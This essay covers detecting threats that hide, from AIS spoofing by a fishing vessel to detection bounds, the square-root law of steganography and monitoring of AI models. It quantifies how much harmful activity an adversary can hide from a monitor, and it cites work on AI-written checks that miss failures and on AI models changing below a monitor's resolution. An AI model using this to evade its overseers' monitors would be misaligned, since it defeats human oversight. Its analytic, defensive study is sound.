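# Detecting threats that hide: deliberate concealment and the limits of machine-learning detection

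## Threat signals, detectors and the ways a threat stays out of sight

Threat detection means watching for signs that someone is preparing or carrying out an attack, a fraud or some other forbidden act. Computer-security teams, intelligence services, banks, fisheries inspectors and companies that run AI services all do it. Much of the watching is now done by machine learning, which uses programs that derive their rules from examples instead of having a person write them. The people being watched often know it and can hide the signs. Even when they hide nothing, most sensors record only part of what they do.

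A fishing arrest in the South Pacific shows several ways a threat can stay out of sight. On 9 July 2026 the police of Tuvalu, an island state responsible for about 750,000 square kilometres of sea, boarded the Chinese longliner Lu Rong Yuan Yu 138. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), designed to prevent collisions and now also used by authorities to follow fishing fleets. Sea Shepherd, the conservation group whose ship carried the police, reports in *Chinese Longliner Arrested in Tuvalu Over Suspected Illegal Fishing Activity* (2026) that the longliner was fishing at night without navigation lights while its AIS placed it near the equator, far outside Tuvalu's waters. The broadcast position was impossible, since its latitude was on the equator but its longitude does not exist, as Selby (2026) reports in *Tuvalu deploys conservation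 NGO to arrest Chinese longliner*. On board, the police found that the fishing authorisation had expired, and they saw the crew throwing overboard sharks that were not in the logbook. Tuvalu fined the ship and released it after 24 days, according to a Sea Shepherd captain cited in The Standard's *Pacific nations detain Chinese, Indonesian boats for illegal fishing* (2026).

The same longliner had earlier operated in Tuvaluan waters with no AIS signal, so the false position was at least its second method of concealment. The patrol also hid its position and staggered its visits, in the hope that fishing crews would think it was in Fiji. Nearly all of this comes from Sea Shepherd, a party to the arrest, and Tuvalu's government did not answer Selby's request for comment. Police caught this ship because its disguise was clumsy, and a false but possible position might have drawn no attention. Most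 illegal fishing in Tuvalu's waters goes undetected, according to FBC News' *Images show gruesome extent of illegal Pacific fishing* (2026), and the ships that police catch are a poor guide to the methods of undetected ships.

### Terms

A *threat signal* is any observable trace that is more likely if a threat is present than if it is not, such as a fishing boat without lights at night. An *indicator* is a threat signal that a monitor has chosen in advance to look for. The *monitor* is the party that watches, including its sensors, detector and analysts. The *detector* is the rule or trained model that turns observations into an alarm or no alarm.

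Global Fishing Watch's *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* (2026) announces a set of indicators. The organisation, which maps the movements of ships, computes 11 of them from AIS data, including meetings with other vessels, time away from port, suspected disabling of AIS and possible identity spoofing. It stresses that the indicators are not evidence of wrongdoing and that authorities should view them together when deciding which ships to inspect.

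An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who learns about the monitor and changes behaviour in response. *Partial visibility* means that the monitor observes only some of what a threat does, whether by chance or by the adversary's design. An *emerging threat* belongs to a type for which the monitor has few or no confirmed past examples.

Four quantities help assess detection. The *detection rate* is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that do. The *base rate* is the share of all observed cases that are real threats. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how many times more probable that observation is under a threat than under harmless activity. A ratio of 1 means the observation carries no information about whether a threat is present.

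An alarming trace can have a ratio close to 1, meaning that it is about as common among less dangerous actors as among more dangerous ones. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Techniques for evading security defences were used by 84.4 per cent of these actors, but the highest-risk and lowest-risk actors used them at roughly the same frequency, so the trace hardly helps to pick out the dangerous ones. Moving from machine to machine inside a victim's network was far rarer, with 54 accounts, and was the strongest marker of high risk. Because the study includes only accounts that Anthropic found and banned, it cannot be used to calculate the ratio between malicious and harmless users, which would be the most useful one for a monitor.

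### Three families of detector

The oldest and simplest family of detectors matches *signatures*, comparing events with a database of known attacks. *Hybrid IDS Using Signature-Based and Anomaly-Based Detection* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection (the search for attackers in computers and networks), says that such a system cannot detect new forms of attack, or old ones that someone has redesigned to get past it. The method relies on the next threat repeating some recorded trait of an earlier one. When that happens, signatures have an advantage, because a match also tells the analyst which attack is under way.

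*Supervised classification* assumes less. People label past cases as harmful or harmless, and a model learns which combinations of features separate the two groups. To be detected, a new threat then only has to resemble the labelled ones in the features the model uses. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, describes the hope that antivirus software of this type will recognise unfamiliar malicious code by the deeper patterns such code shares. But the method requires extensive labelling. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) notes that detectors in this tradition need every attack in the training data to be correctly identified, and that they can detect only the classes someone has modelled.

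A classifier also keeps any pattern that helped it in training, even one that has little to do with harm. Hoffman gives the example of an image model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. He also cites researchers who reverse-engineered a highly accurate commercial antivirus engine. The engine strongly associated certain character sequences with harmless files, so a malicious file that contained them passed as harmless. Engineers can retrain or redesign a detector to resist disguises, which is called *hardening*, but only disguises they already know about.

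*Anomaly detection* builds a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when something departs from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can flag one that nobody has documented. It assumes that threats look unusual and that unusual things are threats. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* (2017) calls the second assumption flawed and links anomaly detection to higher false-positive rates. The alarm is also vague, since it shows the analyst only that something deviated.

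The first assumption, that an intruder's activity differs from legitimate activity, is the more worrying one when the intruder is trying to hide. Hoffman points out that an intruder facing a learned baseline has to mirror legitimate activity in fine detail. That may be difficult, but nothing in the method prevents it. The second assumption is that normal behaviour stays stable. *Drift*, a change over time in the data a detector receives, makes its training examples unrepresentative.

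Papers draw these lines in different places. *Open Set Intrusion Recognition* classes most trained classifiers as "signature" methods and proposes a hybrid that labels an observation "unknown" when it falls outside the range of the training data, whereas an ordinary classifier would assign it to a known class. The threefold division is still useful because the three types fail for different reasons when a threat is new or disguised.

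### Why a monitor sees only part

Ships provide the best data for separating the causes of partial visibility, because satellite radar can count vessels that broadcast nothing. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite images from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions and found that between 72 and 76 per cent of the industrial fishing vessels in the images were missing from public tracking.

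Much of that is simply a lack of coverage. Many vessels are not required to carry AIS, satellite reception is poor along some coasts, and some governments restrict data from receivers on land. Radar also misses some vessels. It detected more than 70 per cent of 25-metre vessels and more than 90 per cent of those 50 metres or longer.

A monitor can also see an act clearly and learn little from it, because people who pose no threat do the same thing. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) looked for ships that had switched off their AIS transponders between 2017 and 2019. Some tuna vessels near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea were probably hiding from pirates. Trawlers off Alaska, which US authorities also track through a separate system, were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors.

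More than 40 per cent of the vessels in the study area had at least one suspected switch-off, so a single one is limited evidence of illegal fishing. If illegal fishers are a small minority, roughly 40 per cent of lawful vessels have a suspected switch-off too, and even if every illegal vessel has one, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed about 2.5. AI companies face the same difficulty with requests for security work that both attackers and defenders make. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic now routes the riskier requests through a programme that verifies defensive users.

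Deliberate hiding is the remaining cause, but AIS signals also vanish when the airwaves are crowded or no satellite is overhead. To isolate deliberate hiding, Welch and colleagues discarded gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, gaps shorter than 12 hours and gaps in areas of poor reception. From the rest, they kept only those where the ship had transmitted at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before the gap. On a labelled test set, the rule had a false-positive rate of 3.72 per cent, and 86 per cent of the gaps it flagged were intentional. In the full data, it flagged 55,368 suspected events, which hid between 3.2 and 6 per cent of fishing-vessel activity.

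Poor coverage seems to hide more at sea than switching off AIS does, although the two figures count different things. The six per cent measures hours lost by ships that use AIS far from shore, while the three-quarters is a share of all industrial fishing vessels visible in mostly coastal waters. Switching off doesn't necessarily matter less, because the hidden hours cluster near the refrigerated cargo ships that take on catch at sea and along the borders of national waters. Disabling events were twice as likely as fishing activity to fall in or beside zones with contested boundaries. Gaps in satellite reception are unrelated to anyone's motives, but an adversary chooses which hours to hide and may hide the important ones.

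A monitor often cannot tell why a signal is missing. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* notes that, of the few hundred vessels on the international list of illegal fishers, only a handful broadcast AIS in 2020 and 2021. Some may have switched it off, and others may never have carried a device. Either way, indicators computed from AIS have almost no data on these vessels, even though authorities have already established wrongdoing.

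### Five forms of concealment

*Suppression* removes the trace a threat would otherwise leave. Welch and colleagues recount that the fishing vessel Oyang 77 disabled its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally in those waters.

*Mimicry* means making the observable features of harmful activity match those of harmless activity. In Hoffman's example, an intruder on a company network behaves as a normal user would.

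*Dilution* spreads harmful activity over time, accounts or places so that no single part stands out. A fraudster might take a trivial sum from each of several thousand customers instead of a large sum from one.

*Decoys* and *flooding* leave the real trace in place and surround it with false ones. If a thief sets off the alarm in every shop on a street, the guards can't tell which shop to run to.

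*Tampering* interferes with the monitor's own system, either the sensor or the data used to train the detector. The Tuvalu longliner tampered with the sensor when it sent a false position, and Hoffman warns that a rival state could corrupt training data before the detector is in use.

These methods undermine a likelihood ratio in different ways. Suppression makes the trace rarer among real threats, and flooding makes it more common where there is no threat. Mimicry brings the probabilities of seeing the trace with and without a threat closer together. Dilution can leave the total evidence intact but split it into pieces too weak to trigger an alarm, so a monitor that links the pieces may recover it. Tampering is worse in one respect, because the monitor keeps using a ratio that no longer holds.

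Concealment can also leave evidence. A silent transponder is a weak sign that a ship is hiding. An impossible longitude is a strong sign of a false broadcast, because hardly any ship sends one unless it is falsifying its position or its equipment is faulty.

### How scattered indicators add up

A single indicator rarely settles anything, and monitors therefore combine several. The rule is simple when the indicators are independent, meaning that, once it is given whether a threat is present, seeing one makes the others neither more nor less likely. The monitor starts from the prior odds, the odds of a threat before any observation, and multiplies them by each likelihood ratio in turn:

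$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

Take prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and five indicators, each with a ratio of 10.

| What the monitor observes | Combined ratio | Odds of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| All five indicators at full strength | 100,000 | 1 to 1 |
| Three at full strength, two out of view | 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| All five, each weakened to a ratio of 2 | 32 | about 1 to 3,100 |

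When the monitor can see all five signs, each unremarkable alone, they raise the odds of a threat from remote to even. If the adversary hides two of them, the odds fall by a factor of 100, and an alarm at that level would be wrong about a hundred times for each time it was right. In the last row, the adversary hides no sign completely but blurs each one until it is only twice as likely with a threat as without one. Surprisingly, this leaves the odds about 31 times lower than hiding two signs perfectly does.

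The middle row treats the two missing indicators as unknown. The result is worse if the monitor did look for them and counts their absence as a sign of innocence. Suppose each indicator appears in half of all real threats and in one harmless case in twenty, which gives the ratio of 10. Its absence then has a ratio of 0.5 to 0.95, or about 0.53, and two absences lower the odds from 1:100 to about 1:360. This calculation assumes that real threats show each sign half of the time, which is false for adversaries who suppress their traces. If the monitor does not allow for this, they benefit twice, because the missing indicators do not raise the odds and their absence lowers them.

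The calculation is also weak because it assumes the signs are independent. If all five have a single common cause, they count as one, and the odds reach only 1 to 10,000. Global Fishing Watch's 11 indicators all derive from AIS, so one false broadcast could affect several at once. Repeated signs raise the same problem. FIU News' *Now you see them* describes a study of West African waters in which 11 ships accounted for 73 per cent of the "dark journeys", trips during which a vessel apparently switched off its AIS on purpose. The researchers sensibly recommend inspecting those ships first. But a captain with a lawful reason to hide from competitors will also go dark repeatedly, so the tenth gap adds much less evidence than the first.

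There are four competing views on how well a monitor can detect threats that an opponent is hiding. The first is that concealment limits detection in a way that no amount of data or computing power can overcome. The second is that a threat has to do certain things to work and cannot hide all of them. The third is that detection must be designed from the start as a contest with an opponent who responds. The fourth is that we should rely on human judgement for warning, and on societies that can withstand attacks nobody foresaw. These views differ on how much of a real attack stays visible whatever the attacker does, and on how much a detector can learn from threats it has seen only in part. They also differ on whether a hardened detector will still work against the next disguise, and on how many false alarms and how much lost time are tolerable when real threats are rare.

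## The view that concealment sets a ceiling on detection

A detector can use only what its monitor observes. If an attack produces the same observations as harmless activity, any detector will raise an alarm equally often for both, no matter how much training data or computing power it has. Few attackers hide that well, but by the same reasoning, any detector can find only a limited share of the attacks that come close.

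### The total variation bound

Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the monitor observes $x$ when a threat is present, and $Q(x)$ the probability that it observes $x$ when the activity is harmless. Here $x$ means everything the monitor sees of one case, such as a ship's whole track or all the log entries of one account. The *total variation distance* measures how far apart these two distributions are:

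$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no observation in common.

However complicated a detector is inside, it sorts the possible observations into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Call the set that raises an alarm $A$. Each observation in $A$ adds $P(x)$ to the detection rate and $Q(x)$ to the false-positive rate, so the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is

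$$\sum_{x\in A}\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\;\le\sum_{x:\,P(x)>Q(x)}\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The inequality holds because observations that are more likely under harmless activity can only lower the difference. The difference is largest when the monitor raises an alarm for exactly those observations whose likelihood ratio is above 1. The final equality holds because both distributions sum to 1, so $P$'s excess on some observations equals its shortfall on the others, and each is half of the total absolute difference. Raising some alarms at random does not help, because a randomised detector only averages over fixed ones.

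*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software for recognising AI-written text, states the same bound for any detector. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), which concerns hidden patterns in networks, uses an equivalent form, in which the smallest achievable sum of the miss rate and the false-positive rate is 1 minus the distance. A detector that never raises an alarm already has a sum of 1, so when the distance is small, even the best detector does only slightly better.

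Suppose the distance between the two distributions is 0.05 and the monitor can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The detection rate then cannot exceed 5.1 per cent, so on average at least 949 of every 1,000 real threats will raise no alarm. A larger model cannot raise this limit, because the limit depends on the distributions, not the detector. Increasing the tolerated false-positive rate tenfold, to 1 per cent, raises the limit only to 6 per cent.

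Even the best possible detector may fall below this cap. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it reaches 5.1 per cent only if all the excess probability under a threat falls on rare observations that are 51 times as likely with a threat as without one. The same distance of 0.05 can also come from small differences across all observations, with no likelihood ratio above about 1.1. The best possible detector would then find about 0.11 per cent of threats at the same false-positive rate.

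The bound is a theorem, but the distance it depends on has to be estimated. A monitor that has seen few real threats can provide only a rough estimate of $P$, and a detector's poor record is weak evidence that it has reached the ceiling. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on AI-written programs that fail without detecting it, reports an experiment in which such a record was misleading. AI agents wrote programs that produced a daily report from a simulated online service, with checks meant to raise an alarm if a change in the service broke the program. Under the usual instructions, the checks of 16 programs missed 95 per cent of 112 failures. For another 16 programs, the instructions explained that only an alarm would bring anyone back to make repairs. Their checks missed none of 122 failures and raised no alarm on days when the service was unchanged. The sample is small, and the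 confidence interval for the second group's miss rate extends to 37 per cent. Still, anyone who had seen only the first group might have concluded that the failures could not be detected.

The distance also depends on what the monitor observes. A ship that broadcasts a false but plausible position may match an honest ship perfectly in AIS data and still show up on satellite radar. Adding radar changes $x$ and both distributions. The ceiling therefore applies to a monitor with its present sensors, and the claim that "no method" can detect a threat means that no method of analysing the available evidence can.

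More observations of the same adversary can raise the ceiling too. For $n$ independent observations, the distance for the whole series is at most the sum of the $n$ single distances, a property that *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) uses to prove that some hidden structures are undetectable. With single distances of 0.05, near-certain detection needs at least about 20 observations, and usually far more. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* recounts two results on AI-written text. In 2023, researchers used the total variation bound to show that every detector must get worse as the models' writing approaches human writing. In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues found that a monitor with many samples needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ of them for reliable detection, where $\delta$ is the single distance. For a distance of 0.05, $1/\delta^2$ is 400.

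An adversary who keeps repeating an act therefore becomes detectable, unless the act grows rarer relative to the surrounding harmless activity as observations accumulate.

### The square-root law

Two fields study how rare the act has to be to escape detection. *Steganography* hides a message inside an innocent object such as a photograph, and *covert communication* hides the fact that anyone is transmitting at all. Both arrive at a square-root law, under which four times as much cover hides only twice as much information. In steganography, the amount of information one can safely hide grows with the square root of the space available, according to Ker (2010) in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. On a noisy channel, the hidden message can grow only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel, according to Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014) in *Covert Communication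 Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*.

The law also covers harmful acts mixed into harmless traffic. Suppose the monitor sees $n$ independent acts and, if an adversary is present, each is harmful with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Harmless acts produce observations with distribution $q$ and harmful ones with distribution $p$, so with an adversary present each observation has distribution $q+\varepsilon(p-q)$. The monitor has to tell $n$ draws from this mixture apart from $n$ draws from $q$.

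The derivation uses the *chi-squared distance*, which weights each squared difference by how rare the observation is in harmless activity:

$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{\big(p(x)-q(x)\big)^2}{q(x)}$$

The chi-squared distance of $p$ from $q$, written $\chi^2$, equals the average likelihood ratio of a harmful act, minus 1. The mixture differs from $q$ by only $\varepsilon(p-q)$, so its chi-squared distance from $q$ is $\varepsilon^2\chi^2$. The law comes from the factor $\varepsilon^2$, which makes each observation a hundred times less informative when harmful acts are ten times rarer.

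A further measure, *relative entropy*, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It never exceeds the chi-squared distance, and for independent acts it adds up, so over all $n$ acts it is at most $n\varepsilon^2\chi^2$. Pinsker's inequality then ties it to total variation, which is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. Together these steps give

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\varepsilon^2\chi^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\chi^2}{2}}$$

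Let $a$ be the largest advantage, meaning detection rate minus false-positive rate, that the adversary is willing to leave the monitor. The expected number of harmful acts is $k=\varepsilon n$, and the adversary is safe with

$$k=a\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\chi^2}}$$

Researchers use relative entropy because the total variation distance between two long series is hard to calculate directly, as *A Finite Block Length Achievability Bound for Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2018) explains. Ker credits the use of relative entropy in steganography to Christian Cachin, whose model bounds the error rates of all possible detectors at once.

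With a chi-squared distance of 1, a harmful act has an average likelihood ratio of 2. Under the formula, the monitor's advantage stays at or below 0.1 with up to about 14 harmful acts among 10,000, or about 141 among 1,000,000. The table shows how these numbers change with the quality of the disguise.

| Average likelihood ratio of a harmful act | Safe among 10,000 acts | Safe among 1,000,000 acts |
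|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | fewer than 1 | about 4 |
| 2 | about 14 | about 141 |
| 1.01 | about 141 | about 1,414 |
| exactly 1 | any number | any number |

The formula guarantees the adversary's safety up to a point, but showing that the adversary cannot go much further requires a separate proof. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) provides one for computer networks. In its model, an authorised sender transmits packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and a hidden sender inserts extra ones. The monitor knows the statistical pattern of the authorised traffic and the hidden sender's method and rate, but cannot check who sent a packet. For the simplest traffic pattern, the paper's formula also gives 14 hidden packets among 10,000 at an advantage of 0.1.

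A monitor can catch a sender who inserts too many packets simply by counting. When it expects 10,000 packets, the actual number typically varies by about 100 either way, so 14 extra packets would go unnoticed but 1,000 would be obvious. Soltani and colleagues prove that once the number of inserted packets grows faster than the square root of the traffic, counting detects them with near certainty, however the sender times them.

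The effect on a monitor depends on what the adversary needs. If an operation must take up a fixed share of the traffic, enough data will expose it, and in Ker's account the chance of missing it falls towards zero exponentially fast. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) makes the same point from the hider's side, since the share that stays hidden tends to zero as traffic grows. In the example above, it falls from 0.14 to 0.014 per cent. But if an operation needs only a fixed number of acts, more traffic makes hiding easier. At a likelihood ratio of 2, a single act is safe among 50 acts, while an operation of 1,000 acts needs 50 million. The ceiling is therefore most serious for attacks that succeed with very few acts. Even above the ceiling, detection shows only that harmful acts are somewhere in the traffic, and the monitor still has to find them.

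### How far the law holds outside the model

The evidence from images is fairly good. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and colleagues, 2008) measured how well four detection methods found messages of various sizes in images of various sizes, and the results followed the law closely. The simple derivation assumes that neighbouring pixels are independent, which they are not, but *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for sequences in which each element depends on the one before it. However, *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) warns that the law is not usable as it stands, because a uniform picture hides a message much less securely than a richly textured one. Presumably a company network also conceals less when it is quiet than when it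 is busy.

Better information gives the monitor only limited help. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) considers a signal hidden beneath an open one and lets the monitor use everything it can physically obtain to subtract the open signal before testing what remains. The amount that can be hidden safely still grows with the square root of the transmission's length, though its size depends on the noise left after the subtraction. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley let the sender secretly choose one of many time slots, so the monitor does not know when to look. This raises the safe amount, but only by a factor of the square root of the logarithm of the number of slots.

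The adversary's ignorance also limits concealment. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) notes that a sender who cannot put a lower limit on the noise at the monitor's receiver has to stay below the square-root rate. In practice, an intruder seldom knows how good the defender's sensors are. Hidden messages face a further constraint because the recipient must be able to find them. Ker shows that, in his setting, sender and recipient need a shared secret key at least proportional in length to the message. A lone embezzler has no recipient and needs no such key, which is one reason to be careful when applying results about messages to other threats.

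In some models the law does not hold, and the hider can do better than it allows. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) cites one in which a message hidden in the timing of a queue can take up a constant share of the traffic, provided the parties share a large enough key. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) finds other steganographic models with the same property and attributes the difference to disagreement over which hiding methods are realistic.

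### Perfect mimicry and its conditions

If harmful acts produce exactly the same observations as harmless ones, $p$ equals $q$ and the chi-squared distance is zero. The limit then disappears, and any share of the traffic could be harmful without giving the monitor an advantage. Ker accordingly finds that a perfect steganographic system can hide an amount of data proportional to the size of the cover. This is the strongest form of the ceiling, and it requires the adversary to meet three conditions.

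To hide perfectly, the adversary must know the exact statistical distribution of harmless activity. Ker doubts that this is realistic and asks how anyone could tell whether a real system was perfect. Someone with unlimited access to genuine covers could avoid the problem by searching for one that happens to carry the desired message, but the search takes enormous work and the message must be tiny. Filler, Ker and Fridrich think it unlikely that anyone will ever build a perfect system for material as complex as digital media, because neither side knows the source well enough. Their doubt also applies to the monitor, which needs an accurate picture of harmless activity to notice a small departure from it and can therefore miss an imperfect disguise.

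The adversary must also control every feature the monitor observes. If a single uncontrolled feature accompanies every harmful act and only one harmless act in a thousand, the number of harmful acts the adversary can safely hide among 10,000 drops from 14 to fewer than one, as the top row of the table shows. If an observation never occurs in harmless activity, as with the Tuvalu longliner's impossible longitude, the chi-squared distance is infinite and the formula guarantees no safety.

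Finally, the disguised acts must still achieve their aim. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (Nagaraj, 2026) considers AI models that keep changing after approval while a monitor tests their outputs. Any test with finite resolution leaves some small changes undetected, although the paper does not derive how large they can be. In the simple model used in its proof, however, a change that is *exactly* invisible alters no output, so it accomplishes nothing. This one model does not settle whether the same holds for fraud or espionage, where the harm often lies in something the monitor never measures, such as what a thief does with a copied file. But it illustrates the main objection to the ceiling, that disguise imposes constraints and a threat cannot meet them all and still achieve its aim.

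### When rivals already act on what they see

The outbreak of war may be unpredictable for a different reason. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) starts from the political scientist James Fearon's argument that war is costly, so two states that both knew how it would end would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon gives several explanations for why states sometimes fight anyway. Gartzke considers the most important to be that states have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it.

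When a state makes its rival an offer, it already takes into account what it can observe, such as the size of the rival's army. A strong rival gets a better offer, so its visible strength gives it no extra reason to fight. A crisis must then turn into war because of something the other side did not observe, and an outside analyst will rarely know more than the governments involved. Visible evidence therefore becomes less useful for predicting war as rivals use it more thoroughly in their bargaining.

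Gartzke gives the example of two states dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side $20. War is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any division between $31 and $69 to fighting. Gartzke then makes state B's cost secret, with every value from zero to $C$ dollars equally likely. State A makes a demand, and B fights if its cost is low enough to make war better than accepting. Gartzke calculated that A's best demand leads to war half of the time, so a forecaster would do no better than someone tossing a coin.

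The calculation was wrong, as Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, later showed. State A must take its own cost of war into account, and so it demands less. The probability of war is then

$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{10}{C}$$

which is 30 per cent when $C$ is 50, the highest value the example allows. Coletta and Gartzke conclude that large samples of crises test the theory less well than Gartzke had thought, because researchers who cannot measure the costs of war do not know what frequency of war to expect.

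Their correction also weakens the argument for a ceiling. If war costs state A $c_A$, the same steps give a probability of war of $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{c_A}{2C}$. With $C$ at 50, the probability is 50 per cent if war costs A nothing and 10 per cent if it costs A $40. In the model, both states know A's cost and already act on it, yet it still changes the probability of war. A forecaster who knew it could rank crises by risk, although nobody could tell which of several equally risky crises would end in war.

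Gartzke's argument still allows for considerable forecasting. He describes rationalist theories as "predictors not of war, but of peace", because they can rule out the many pairs of states that lack the means or the motive to fight. He expects prediction to improve where states can signal their resolve credibly without going to war. He also excludes wars that begin because neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain as power shifts, which he believes are rare. His argument requires states' beliefs to be correct on average. He quotes Fearon's view that academics could predict better than leaders can only if leaders had significant cognitive biases, and whether they do is an empirical question.

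Bluffing connects this argument to the total variation bound. A weak state that wants concessions imitates a resolved one, and its bluff works only if it looks genuine. This reverses the usual mimicry, since the harmless case is disguised as the dangerous one. The effect on the monitor is the same, because the distance between the two distributions does not depend on which case imitates the other.

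The same reasoning applies to monitors that stop what they recognise. If a bank blocks every payment that shows a known sign of fraud, only frauds without those signs will succeed, and a study of successful frauds will make the signs look useless even though they work. But the argument holds only where someone has already acted on the visible evidence. Fisheries inspectors who can board only a handful of ships leave many suspicious tracks unexamined, and they could catch more illegal fishing with the signs they already have.

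## The view that a working threat cannot hide everything

People who are optimistic about detection argue that an adversary has to take certain steps to do harm, that some of those steps leave traces, and that removing the traces makes the attack slower, smaller or less likely to succeed. If they are right, most threats that work cannot mimic normal activity perfectly, and a monitor should concentrate on the traces whose removal would weaken the attack most.

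### The Pyramid of Pain

*The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2013), from computer security, is the best-known ranking of indicators by how much trouble attackers face once defenders detect and block each one.

| Indicator, from lowest to highest | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
|---|---|
| Hash value, a fingerprint computed from a file | Change one bit of the file |
| IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network | Use another address |
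| Domain name, such as a website's | Register and host a new one, which can take a day or two to become visible |
| Artefacts, distinctive traces on a network or computer | Work out what gave the tool away, then alter it |
| Tools, the attacker's own software | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures, the way the attacker works | Learn new behaviour or give up |

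Bianco was reacting to a report by the security company Mandiant on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army. Defenders eagerly discussed the report's list of domain names, but he saw far less interest in an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools. The group would have found those traces harder to change than its domain names.

In the pyramid, an accurate indicator is not necessarily a durable one. A hash is the most accurate indicator, because two different files almost never share one, but it stops matching as soon as the attacker makes a trivial change to the file. Low-level indicators can also come to implicate the wrong people. DShield's *IOC's turning into IOOI's* describes alarms about innocent cloud customers who had "inherited" an IP address that someone else had used maliciously hours or weeks before. The article also calls the ranking a "Pyramid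 of Effort" for defenders, because matching addresses and hashes is trivial, while detecting behaviour takes work.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at the US non-profit MITRE, based a method on the ranking in 2023. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) adopts the ranking's premise that detection at higher levels forces the adversary to spend more effort. This is plausible, but Bianco supports it only with examples and does not measure the effort.

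The level for tools has also become less useful than it looks, because it mostly covers software that attackers bring with them. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don’t Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) reports that tools built into the victim's system appeared in 84 per cent of the high-severity incidents recorded by the security company Bitdefender. Blocking those tools would also stop the administrators who need them. That leaves the attacker's behaviour, which takes the most effort to detect.

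### Incidental and required features

A feature is *incidental* if the threat would work just as well without it, and *required* if the threat would fail without it. Bianco's discussion of IP addresses illustrates both. Almost any attack over a network needs some address to make a connection, but it doesn't need any particular one, so a list of bad addresses targets an incidental feature.

However, a good indicator must be necessary for the threat and rare in harmless activity, and few features are both. A threat may need a network connection, for example, but every employee who reads email has one too, so the likelihood ratio for a network connection is close to 1.

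A delay that was hard to hide exposed a remote worker at Amazon. According to Express Computer's *Invisible to humans, obvious to AI*, he had valid credentials, had passed the hiring checks and used approved tools, but his keystrokes arrived about 110 milliseconds late. An investigation then found that someone abroad was controlling the computer as part of a North Korean scheme. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip to a computer 10,000 kilometres away takes about 100 milliseconds, however well the worker imitates a local employee. Avoiding the delay would require a person near the computer, which costs money and adds someone who could be caught. A poor home connection can also cause delays, so the late keystrokes were only a reason to investigate.

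People still get caught because of incidental features. TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* recounts that in 2025 the security company Exabeam unknowingly hired a North Korean using a stolen identity. His username, which he could easily have changed, was already on a list of suspected North Korean accounts and triggered an alarm at his first login. Exabeam's systems then produced scattered alerts about a download from a malicious site, an attempt to use an outside private network, remote-control software and a streaming service. The company's security chief said each alert could have been little more than noise on its own.

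Exabeam, which sells the AI agent, credits it with combining the alerts into a finding. But Exabeam's staff had already isolated the laptop because of the username, so the case is better evidence for keeping simple indicators than for the agent's usefulness.

### What several sensors add

An adversary who faces several sensors has to hide different features at once. Suppose five sensors each miss 70 per cent of threats. If their misses are independent, the probability that a threat escapes all five is $0.7^5$, or about 17 per cent. But if one disguise defeats them all, the same threats escape every sensor, and the miss rate stays at 70 per cent.

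False alarms also add up. If each sensor wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, again independently, at least one of the five will flag $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9 per cent, of them. The monitor can reduce this rate by waiting until two sensors agree.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection rate, independent misses | Detection rate, one disguise defeats all | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor responds | 30% | 30% | 1% |
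| Any of five responds | 83% | 30% | 4.9% |
| At least two of five respond | 47% | 30% | 0.1% |

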